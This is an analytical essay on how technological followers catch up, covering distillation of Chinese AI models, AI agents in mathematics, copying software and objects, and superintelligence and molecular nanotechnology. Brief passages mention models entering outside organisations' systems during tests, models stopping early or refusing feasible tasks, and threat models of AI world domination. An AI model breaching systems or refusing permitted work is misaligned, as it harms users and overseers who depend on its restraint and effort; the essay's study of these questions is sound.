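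Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works better for some models than for others. Engineers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. Among the smaller Chinese models trained on R1's outputs, the largest solved 72.6% of the competition problems, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. A follower still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

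In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Outsiders cannot check the account data Anthropic used for the attributions, and Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for export controls against them. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect the practice, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

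Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes K3 as tying with an OpenAI model in a public ranking of text models. The following week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked a factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the German broadcaster DW. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models.

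### People and papers

Researchers who change employers bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI notes that they move both from richer companies to poorer ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and the other way. Leading companies pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is twofold even after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so movement between employers probably helps Chinese followers less than American ones.

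Meta's case is the closest to a test of how much hiring helps a developer catch up. Its Llama 4 model of April 2025 was about 12 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on very large pay packages, and its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was less than 3 points behind. But some of the gain would have come without the new staff, because Meta was also spending much more on computing, and Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, while the method for building one had been public since January 2025.

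Published papers help leaders as well as followers. OpenAI can use DeepSeek's GRPO, just as DeepSeek can use Google's published designs. Followers do not always need a full description. Epoch AI cites a small group of academics who came close to matching AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program of Google's DeepMind, within seven months and with limited public information. However, protein structure was already an active research field, so the academics, like DeepSeek, may have been well prepared.

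### Computing power

Even with all these channels, a follower must still pay for computing, a cost that plays much the same role in AI as the plants did in bomb programs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to learn a lot on their own.

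Export controls had already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but the companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for large-scale access of this kind. People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot expect its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

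A longer interval between releases lengthens the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. If Moonshot's models are five months behind on release day, the lag grows to 11 months before the next release with a six-month cycle and to 17 months with a yearly one. The longer cycle raises the average lag from eight months to 11. With less computing power, the models would probably also start further behind.

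Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model about four times the size of its existing one. One person told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly to blame. If so, the delay is rare direct evidence that followers depended on rivals' outputs. The same person said the chip rule could push the release into 2027, so it will be hard to tell how much of any further delay comes from losing rivals' outputs and how much from losing computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on the smaller model and which the company says can match models three to four times as large because of a new design.

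## Which shortcuts an AI system could use

Engineers at DeepSeek and Z.ai learn from rivals, but an AI system can also be a follower itself when given a problem that another group has already solved. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where AI models began to settle famous open problems in 2026. A proof needs no uranium or factory, and a program such as Lean can check every step of it. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see how much news of a success and written knowledge help an AI, but it provides little evidence about objects and manual skill.

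### Does it help a model to know that a solution exists?

Unlike the German physicists of 1942, a model has no career to lose if it fails, but news of someone else's success might still help it because many models give up early. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents up to three hours for each of 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes. When the researchers kept restarting the agents and telling them how much time was left, Claude's score rose from zero to four, GPT-6.1-sol's from two to seven and GPT-6-luna's from zero to two. The open models, which had worked longer without being pushed, hardly changed.

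The agents that stopped early behaved like the sponsor in the search model who quits while untested routes remain. News that a technology works should help that kind of follower most. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) argues that models often stop because they underestimate what they can do. DeepSeek's R1, for example, refused to write out the 1,023 moves of a puzzle because it considered this impossible by hand. Goedecke expects the problem to shrink as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data and turn up in models' web searches, which would be a demonstration effect for AI models.

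OpenAI produced something like this effect without any news that someone else had succeeded. In July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that if no single line holds two parts of a network together, some collection of loops passes along every line exactly twice. Nobody had a proof at the time, but according to OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, the company told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, not to search for whether the problem was open, and to work for at least eight hours.

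The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks most of the prompt ChatGPT was given for the proof was meant to make the model put in the effort, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The proof turned out to be short. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people away from some fairly easy problems, so news of a solution might have helped human mathematicians too.

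OpenAI also told the model in its instruction that the conjecture was true, so no agent had to look for a counterexample. Real news of a result often reveals whether a conjecture is true or false. Human experts had mostly tried to prove Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposes a limit on how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model showed that the conjecture was false. Scientific American reported that few people would have pursued such a long construction without some sign that it would lead to a result.

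Anthropic employees soon said that their Mythos model could also disprove the Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model had disproved. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos often takes a different route from OpenAI's, which suggests that it was not just repeating the published proof. But by then Anthropic's staff knew that the conjecture was false and that the problem was worth the computing time. A searcher that would otherwise divide its effort equally between proving and disproving a conjecture saves half the work by learning which to attempt.

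A direct test would give a model the same problems and hours in every run, but tell it in only half the runs that a solution exists. Neither OpenAI's prompt nor the restarts in *OpenFrontiers* comes close to that. OpenAI published the instructions for one success, without any comparison, and the restarted agents got more time as well as more encouragement. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested models on randomly chosen conjectures, also told them not to infer that a conjecture was unsolvable because it was labelled open. This suggests that the habit is common, but the test didn't measure the instruction's effect.

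The closest thing to a direct test gave models the opposite message, that a problem may have no solution. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that models of the time usually invented answers to school-level problems that researchers had altered to make them unsolvable. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5 each got about 13 to 14% of these right, which rose to 30% and 26% respectively after they saw one example of an unsolvable problem. Models seem to assume that exam questions are solvable and famous conjectures are hopeless, and a little information can change either assumption. A model wrongly told that a proof exists may therefore make one up. A proof checker would catch the error, so the false claim would waste computing time but not produce a false theorem.

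### Nearly simultaneous proofs

Two AI-assisted proofs of the same result can appear close together without news of the first speeding up the second. In several cases from 2026, the groups shared a question or a tool, and neither knew that the other had succeeded.

In July, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two professors in California, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, submitted papers three hours apart. Both papers showed how to encrypt a message efficiently so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. Hall explains in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked and redirected the model every two hours, while the professors used a system built at Sahai's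 university to make models propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. The tool had changed since then, and both teams used it when they did because of the talk in Berkeley.

A capable model may also solve the same problem almost every time it tries. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), the model refuted a conjecture about sums and products of numbers in seven of eight independent trials. If results are that repeatable, anyone who has the model and thinks of the question can get the answer, and when they get it depends mainly on when they ask.

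Models from different companies can also arrive at the same result. On 19 July the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, which he had found with Claude. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou then said an internal OpenAI model had found essentially the same one. Boldt's *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that Lou also released the prompt. Lou posted after Alpöge, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that its model had not seen the published counterexample.

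The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a harder case to explain. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which each of n variables must be set to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, which dates from 1999, the number of steps grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some c greater than 1, whatever method is used. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced computer-checked proofs that this is false. Their models had found methods whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, although Anthropic's is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10000 variables.

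Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that both companies date the main discovery to 16 October and that they did not coordinate. If each discovery was equally likely to fall on any day in a 100-day period, the two would share a day by chance only one time in a hundred. A common cause is therefore more likely than chance. Both companies had strong new models and were looking for famous problems to try them on, and some published idea or rumor may have pointed both to this one. The shared announcement date is less surprising, because a company that expects a rival to publish has good reason to publish as well.

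A rumor changed the publication date of a paper related to the unique games conjecture, which says roughly that certain problems with many conflicting rules are too hard even to solve approximately. On 11 September, friends told Dor Minzer of MIT that OpenAI had apparently proved the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Three days later, Minzer and two students put a 95-page paper on a related conjecture online. They had found their proof in April and had been writing it up since, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The rumor made them publish sooner, with the explanations unfinished, but the dates of the rumor and the paper alone would wrongly suggest that the news led to a proof in three days. OpenAI released its stronger result on 6 October.

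News had its clearest effect on a problem it was not about. OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar award, had been solved. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. On 8 September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The rumors suggested what AI could now do and that a rival was ahead, which led OpenAI to start the work and spend money on it, as the search model predicts. The work then took a week.

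OpenAI may have had other help even here. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions with Alpöge. He asked whether OpenAI had learned what direction their work was taking, and whether private material from its coding tool had contributed. OpenAI said that it had not accessed their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the two approaches appeared to be different. So a mathematician who uses an AI tool could pass on unpublished ideas without anyone stealing them.

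### What a model gains from reading

Models learn much of the published literature during training, so access to a library might add little. Yao and colleagues tested this by giving the agents the same 40 problems under three conditions. The ranges cover all seven agents, with and without restarts.

| What the agent could consult | Problems solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 to 7 |
| literature published before any of the solutions | 0 to 5 |
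| the live web, including the solutions | 1 to 27 |

The older literature made no consistent difference, but access to the solutions helped a great deal. In 167 of the 181 successes with the live web, the agent had fetched a published solution, which is the full recipe in the terms of the search model. Agents failed to solve one problem posed by Erdős in all 28 attempts without the live web, but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with it, each time after opening the problem's web page or a discussion that linked to a proof.

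Some models may have seen a solution in training, or may come from the company whose AI first found it. Excluding problems where either may apply to GPT-6.1-sol, the best performer, leaves only 15. It solved four of these without reading anything and 12 with web access. Copying was not automatic, since 34 of the 40 problems had a public proof that a computer could check, and the best agent still solved only 27.

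Problems that nobody has solved are much harder for models. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty. They gave each model $300 of computing per problem and an offline library of 476,000 papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and four other models solved none. In the First Proof project, by contrast, mathematicians set ten questions that they had already answered but not published, and seven received an acceptable answer from at least one of four AI systems.

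The gap does not measure the value of knowing that an answer exists, because the tests differed in other ways. Bloom picked hard problems, the First Proof questions had short answers, and only Adamczewski and Bloom required computer-checkable proofs. A problem that someone has solved is also likely to be easier than one that nobody has managed to solve, so learning that a problem has been solved suggests that it is easier. Choi's rival firm reasoned in the same way about an opponent's success.

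AI has been especially useful for finding published knowledge that people had forgotten. Scientific American, citing a page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column within months, mostly by searching the literature. Two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. A human follower might have repeated that work without knowing it had been published.

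An AI system can also learn from a stronger model's answers through distillation. It could also steal knowledge that is in neither papers nor answers. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and other companies acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

### Copying a program and copying a thing

Software is what AI systems copy best. Programmers write source code that people can read, a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine, and customers normally receive only the instructions. Volunteers used to spend years working backwards from a video game to source code that would produce it. By October 2026, hobbyists were doing this with AI agents, 404 Media reported that month, and decomp.dev, one of the field's main websites, had announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

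Rebuilding a game's source code suits AI because the original program provides an automatic test, as TechSpot pointed out. An agent writes source code for one small part of the game, compiles it and compares the result with the same part of the original. If they differ, the comparison shows where, and the agent tries again. A part that matches stays correct while the agent works on the next. The compiler usually discards the programmers' comments and the names they gave to variables and functions, so the agent can't recover those, but the rebuilt game will run.

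Such a test rarely exists for physical objects. Tupolev's engineers could measure a B-29 panel, but they had to make and load their own to find out whether it was as strong. Each wrong guess about how to make an alloy like the Nene engine's uses up a batch of metal and the time needed to test it.

The speed of checking an attempt matters as much as the accuracy. If a check takes one second, an agent can make 86,400 attempts in a day. If it takes six weeks, as testing a new material easily might, one laboratory bench can test fewer than nine attempts a year. An AI that guesses no better than a human engineer can therefore copy software much faster, but would copy an engine only slightly faster. Better guesses or accurate simulations would help with the engine, but a simulation that could replace the test would need to contain much of the knowledge that the copier lacks.

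Clones of office software, which also appeared in 2026, fall between the two. A user can see what a menu command does, so an agent can imitate it, but it can't use a byte-by-byte comparison to tell when the imitation is complete. Reports describe these clones as mostly functional.

### Skill that nobody has written down

AI proofs depend partly on the skill of the people who write the prompts. Boldt warns that prompting could become a secret art, like the methods for solving cubic equations that sixteenth-century mathematicians hid from one another. OpenAI's two-page prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture contains a good deal of this skill. In it, OpenAI instructs the model to keep its agents from all adopting the same attractive idea, and to have some agents attack every proposed proof by looking for particular mistakes that are easy to make with this conjecture. Once OpenAI had published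 the prompt, any mathematician, or any model that read it, could use the same techniques. Prompting skill is easy to pass on because all of it ends up as text.

AI models seem to help less with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI finished the whole series of tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the result fits Collins's findings on laser builders and experiments on how people learn complex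 tasks, where written advice does not replace a teacher who can watch the learner work.

When machines already do the handling, an AI system can avoid the problem. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40% over more than 36,000 reactions. Robots could do this work because it consisted of repeatedly mixing small amounts of liquid. The model could use the measurements from each round in the next, which made the task more like rebuilding a game than casting a turbine blade.

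In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually needs specialised biology models. The GPT-6 models had some help from specialised ones, and people with laboratory skills still had to make and test the proteins to find out which worked. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to the news site UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*. At that rate a laboratory has to make and test about nine proteins for each success.

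An AI could also hire that skill, as Merle Tuve did when he wanted a cyclotron, by paying a technician or a company that does laboratory work to order. It would then depend on what the technician noticed and put into words, like the laser builders who relied on a go-between. Cameras and instruments would give an AI more information than a written report, but even working beside Chinese steelworkers, Soviet experts needed about three years to train them.

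Practice with robots could have a larger effect. Each person has to learn a skill anew, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi thought bomb design could be lost. A model that learned a skill by practising on a robot would store it in its weights, and every copy of the model could then use it on similar equipment. The tacit knowledge would be in a file, as easy to copy or steal as a drawing. The first robot would still have to practise in real time, with materials that break and run out, and a skill learned on one machine might not transfer well to another.

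| Channel | What an AI can get now | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| News that it works | reports of successes, or simply an instruction to assume that a solution exists | nobody has measured the gain separately from extra time and computing, and a false assumption can produce invented answers |
| Written knowledge | much of the open literature from training, and new solutions from the web | finding and adapting a solution, and details that nobody published |
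| The object | finished software, which an agent can rebuild and check automatically | physical copies take materials and time to make and test, and may not reveal how the original was made |
| Skilled people | published prompts, robots for repetitive experiments, and people it could pay | written advice adds little to a novice's hands, and robot practice takes real time |

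## Building something first: nature and physical theory as evidence that it is possible

An AI system that rebuilds a video game or reads a published proof depends on people who succeeded before it. A first mover has no news of earlier success, documents or finished object to learn from. Some writers think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hardly need these aids, because living things and established physics already show much of what is possible. Their main example is molecule-sized machinery.

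### Cells as proof that molecular machines work

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Molecular Engineering* (1981) that learning to design proteins would open a path to building devices with atomic precision. His *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a new edition of a 1986 book, gives the full argument. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read a strand of RNA and link amino acids into a protein in the order the strand specifies. The laws of nature therefore allow programmable machines of this size. Drexler expected engineers to design new protein machines, use those to build machines from tougher materials, and eventually build "assemblers" that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers.

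Drexler also draws most of his answers to doubters from cells. Heat constantly jostles molecules, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because some of its enzymes check and correct the copy. Molecular machinery doesn't need a living cell around it either, since biologists have separated ribosomes into more than fifty different molecules, mixed these in test tubes and got working ribosomes again. A harder question is why evolution never produced an assembler if assemblers are possible. Drexler replies that evolution works through small changes, and that a cell, like a factory that has to keep running, has no chance to replace its old system.

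Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, apply this reasoning to AI in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement on the book's website. They describe algae as solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. They treat such organisms as a lower bound on what is possible, because the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and evolution struggles to make changes that help only in combination. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanotechnology, calculated that an artificial red blood cell with a diamond or corundum shell could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might fail, but they guess that a superintelligence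 could work out such machines mostly by thinking, without a long period of testing.

In 1986 Drexler forecast that assemblers and related technology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years. Forty years later nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, but few people have tried. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found a few small non-profit organisations focused explicitly on the subject and little attention to it in universities. Engineers have largely taken the first step on Drexler's path. The best programs of 1986 could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, but AI systems now design new proteins that bind their targets. The later steps, from protein machines to machines made of tougher material, remain unproven.

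### Birds, the sun and the brain

Even a sound existence proof can give a builder little idea of which tools to use or how long the work will take. Four examples show how much the eventual machine can differ from its model in nature.

| Natural example | What it proves | How engineers have approached it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | bodies heavier than air can fly | fixed wings and a separate engine |
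| The sun | fusion can release energy steadily | magnetic fields or lasers, with a different fuel |
| The brain | a physical system can have general intelligence | training on huge amounts of text and other data, with far more computation |
| Ribosomes | programmable molecular machines can build proteins in water | redesigned proteins so far, and no general assembler |

Birds misled inventors for centuries, because a bird's wing both lifts it and pushes it forward. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley separated the two jobs, and in 1903 the Wright brothers flew a powered aircraft with fixed wings and propellers. But the Wrights also noticed that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built an aircraft whose wings twisted. Inventors could not easily have known in advance which features of birds to copy. Aircraft have since far surpassed birds, which supports the claim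 that nature sets only a lower bound on what is possible.

Hans Bethe and other physicists worked out in the late 1930s how the sun fuses hydrogen. The sun holds its hot gas together by gravity and fuses hydrogen so slowly that a cubic metre of its core gives off only a few hundred watts. A power station needs a faster reaction, so it needs a different fuel, about ten times the temperature and another way to hold the gas. In December 2022 Livermore's laser facility got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet that had received 2 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid. As of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity. Hardly any physicist doubted in those decades that fusion was possible, and the delay came from the work of finding a workable design and building it.

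The brain gives AI developers similar encouragement. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain has used by adulthood. Much more efficient learning must therefore be possible. Nobody knows how the brain does it, but developers have still built models that reach expert level in many subjects.

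Nature can sometimes show how far a technology could go, as well as that it is possible. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that DNA uses about 50 atoms to store one bit of information. Allowing 100 atoms per bit, he calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lecture remarkably prescient, and it did foresee extreme miniaturisation. But by their figures, the storage element in a modern memory card still uses about 6,000 times as much space per bit as Feynman's cube. DNA let Feynman make a sound estimate of what was possible, but not of when it would be achieved.

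### A calculation that moved governments

In 1940 no atomic bomb existed in nature or anywhere else, so physicists had to rely on theory. That March, Frisch and Peierls wrote a memorandum for the British government on a bomb made of pure uranium-235. They estimated that it would need about a pound, an estimate roughly a hundred times too low for a bare sphere. They were still right that a bomb was feasible, because an aircraft could carry the true amount too. They also suggested separating the uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses differences in temperature, but the Americans later found that this method could do only the first stage of the separation.

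The memorandum led to a British study, the MAUD report, whose conclusions reached the United States in 1941. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, American scientists had spent two years without considering the fast neutrons that a uranium bomb needs. Slow neutrons, the more obvious choice, would let the uranium blow itself apart before much of it had split. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. A calculation had made the bomb credible almost four years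 before anyone exploded one, though the attack on Pearl Harbor also affected the decision to commit.

Theory worked here partly because an experiment had come first. Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and Frisch and Peierls used measurements from tiny samples to calculate how a larger lump would behave. They were still unsure of a few quantities, but physicists could measure those before anyone built a plant. Calculations can also make an unworkable design look good, as happened with the first American concept for a hydrogen bomb, or make a workable bomb look impractical, as Heisenberg's did on the night of Hiroshima.

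A superintelligence might check such a calculation itself, without needing someone like Oliphant to draw attention to it. It would still have to know which of the calculation's assumptions needed to be tested by measurement.

### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's assemblers rested on assumptions that chemistry would not support. He had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and so sticky that atoms would not come off them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between the two.

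Drexler replied that assemblers would have no such fingers. Like enzymes, they would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and each molecule's own bonds would hold its other atoms in place. Smalley then asked what would act as the enzyme. A real enzyme would need water, he argued, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If it worked without water, Drexler was proposing a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

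Drexler's answer was a miniature factory that used computers, conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes. He argued that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules cannot react if they never meet. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually not be the intended one and that very few reactions would work reliably.

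Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what ribosomes prove. Drexler took them as evidence that machines can position molecules, but Smalley thought they showed how much such positioning depends on water and large, flexible enzymes. The dispute depended on how many reactions would work with mechanical positioning alone, and neither man offered an experiment to settle that. Drexler pointed out that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, while Smalley treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work.

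Congress had asked for an independent view on whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials and devices. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that they could, for products of moderate complexity. It then considered systems like Drexler's and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their error rates, speed or efficiency, or what they could make. A model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the models. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, emphasised that recommendation, not the doubts.

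The committee wanted measurements because an assembler could fail almost every time or work almost every time depending on its error rate, which nobody had measured. If a machine places N parts and makes an error with probability e each time, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − e)^N. With 100,000 parts and one error in 10,000, only about one product in 22,000 would be perfect. At the error rate of DNA copying, one in 100 billion, only about one product in a million would have a flaw. Error correction can lower the rate, as it does in cells, but engineers would have to build that too.

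The committee compared the idea with the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, but the first satellite did not fly until 54 years after his paper, so both supporters and skeptics of the idea can cite the comparison.

Experiments since then have partly answered Smalley. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* describes a method in which a flat surface, instead of fingers, lines up the molecules and a very fine probe moves them into place. This is a long way from a factory that makes copies of itself. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes artificial molecular machines as impressive but practically still at the proof-of-concept stage.

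### What more intelligence could shorten

The search model in an earlier section used a probability p that a technology is possible, n candidate routes, and t years to test each. Evidence from nature and theory raises p for a first mover, much as news of a success does for a follower, but only for technologies close enough to the natural example. The existence of ribosomes raises p a great deal for machines made of protein and less for machines made of diamond. Simulation can reduce n by ruling out routes before anyone tries them, while the time needed for experiments and construction largely determines t.

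If one of four routes works and each takes two years to test, trying them one at a time takes five years on average. Suppose half of each test is thinking and half is building and measuring, and an AI makes the thinking instantaneous. The average search then takes two and a half years. If simulation also rules out two wrong routes, the search takes a year and a half on average, and if simulation identifies the right route, it takes one year. That is five times as fast as the original search, even if the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person. To speed up the search further, the AI would have to shorten the building and measuring.

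In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast. But they think a superintelligence could also reduce the time spent on experiments by finding the answer in old data, replacing a slow test with many quick ones, combining several experiments in one, or building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true.

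Yudkowsky and Soares's examples support a weaker claim than their argument needs. The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, with most of the mapping done in the last two. Better methods clearly sped up the end of the project, but they took over a decade to develop and use. Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in 1915, and astronomers confirmed it on new data in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But confirming a theory is easier than making a device, which can fail in ways the theory does not cover. The gas centrifuge supports their argument better. Ord, drawing on earlier research, reports that American and Soviet teams abandoned it during the war because they had settled on a basic design too early. Small teams later made it work with minor changes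 that used existing engineering, so a better designer might have saved years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more broadly that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that this would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. That is far more than needed, even after they raise the requirement tenfold to allow for slow experiments.

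The tenfold penalty is the weak point because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a slow experiment. A trial that has to run for five years takes five years however much thinking researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while drug development lagged. They also expect researchers to design experiments with extraordinary care, run many at once and eventually have robots carry them out. In 2026, AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in laboratory work, which fits their view that progress would be uneven.

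Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that an average rate of progress is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. A century's progress in a decade might or might not include molecular nanotechnology. Whether an AI could build an assembler first depends on how long that one technology would take, which in turn depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

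The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can turn ideas into useful technology. People learn much of what they need only by using a technology, and they have to go slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, makes a similar point about biology in *Future of Science Technology QA July 18 2025 Transcript* (2025), where he says researchers often have to run an experiment to see what happens. He adds that they can automate the experiments. At one company, scientists write a program, and robots and people carry out the work.

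The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the time experiments take is unavoidable. Software can go from idea to test in seconds, so the optimists are already largely right about software. A drug trial that must show whether people live longer has to follow them long enough to tell. Molecular machines work very fast, so testing a finished one might take little time, but building the first one with today's instruments could take much longer.

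### How long a first mover could stay alone

Nick Bostrom calls the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom thought that a project could reach it if its lead over the others became large enough, and that a fast increase in AI capability would make this more likely. Even a small delay could then matter. A rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month.

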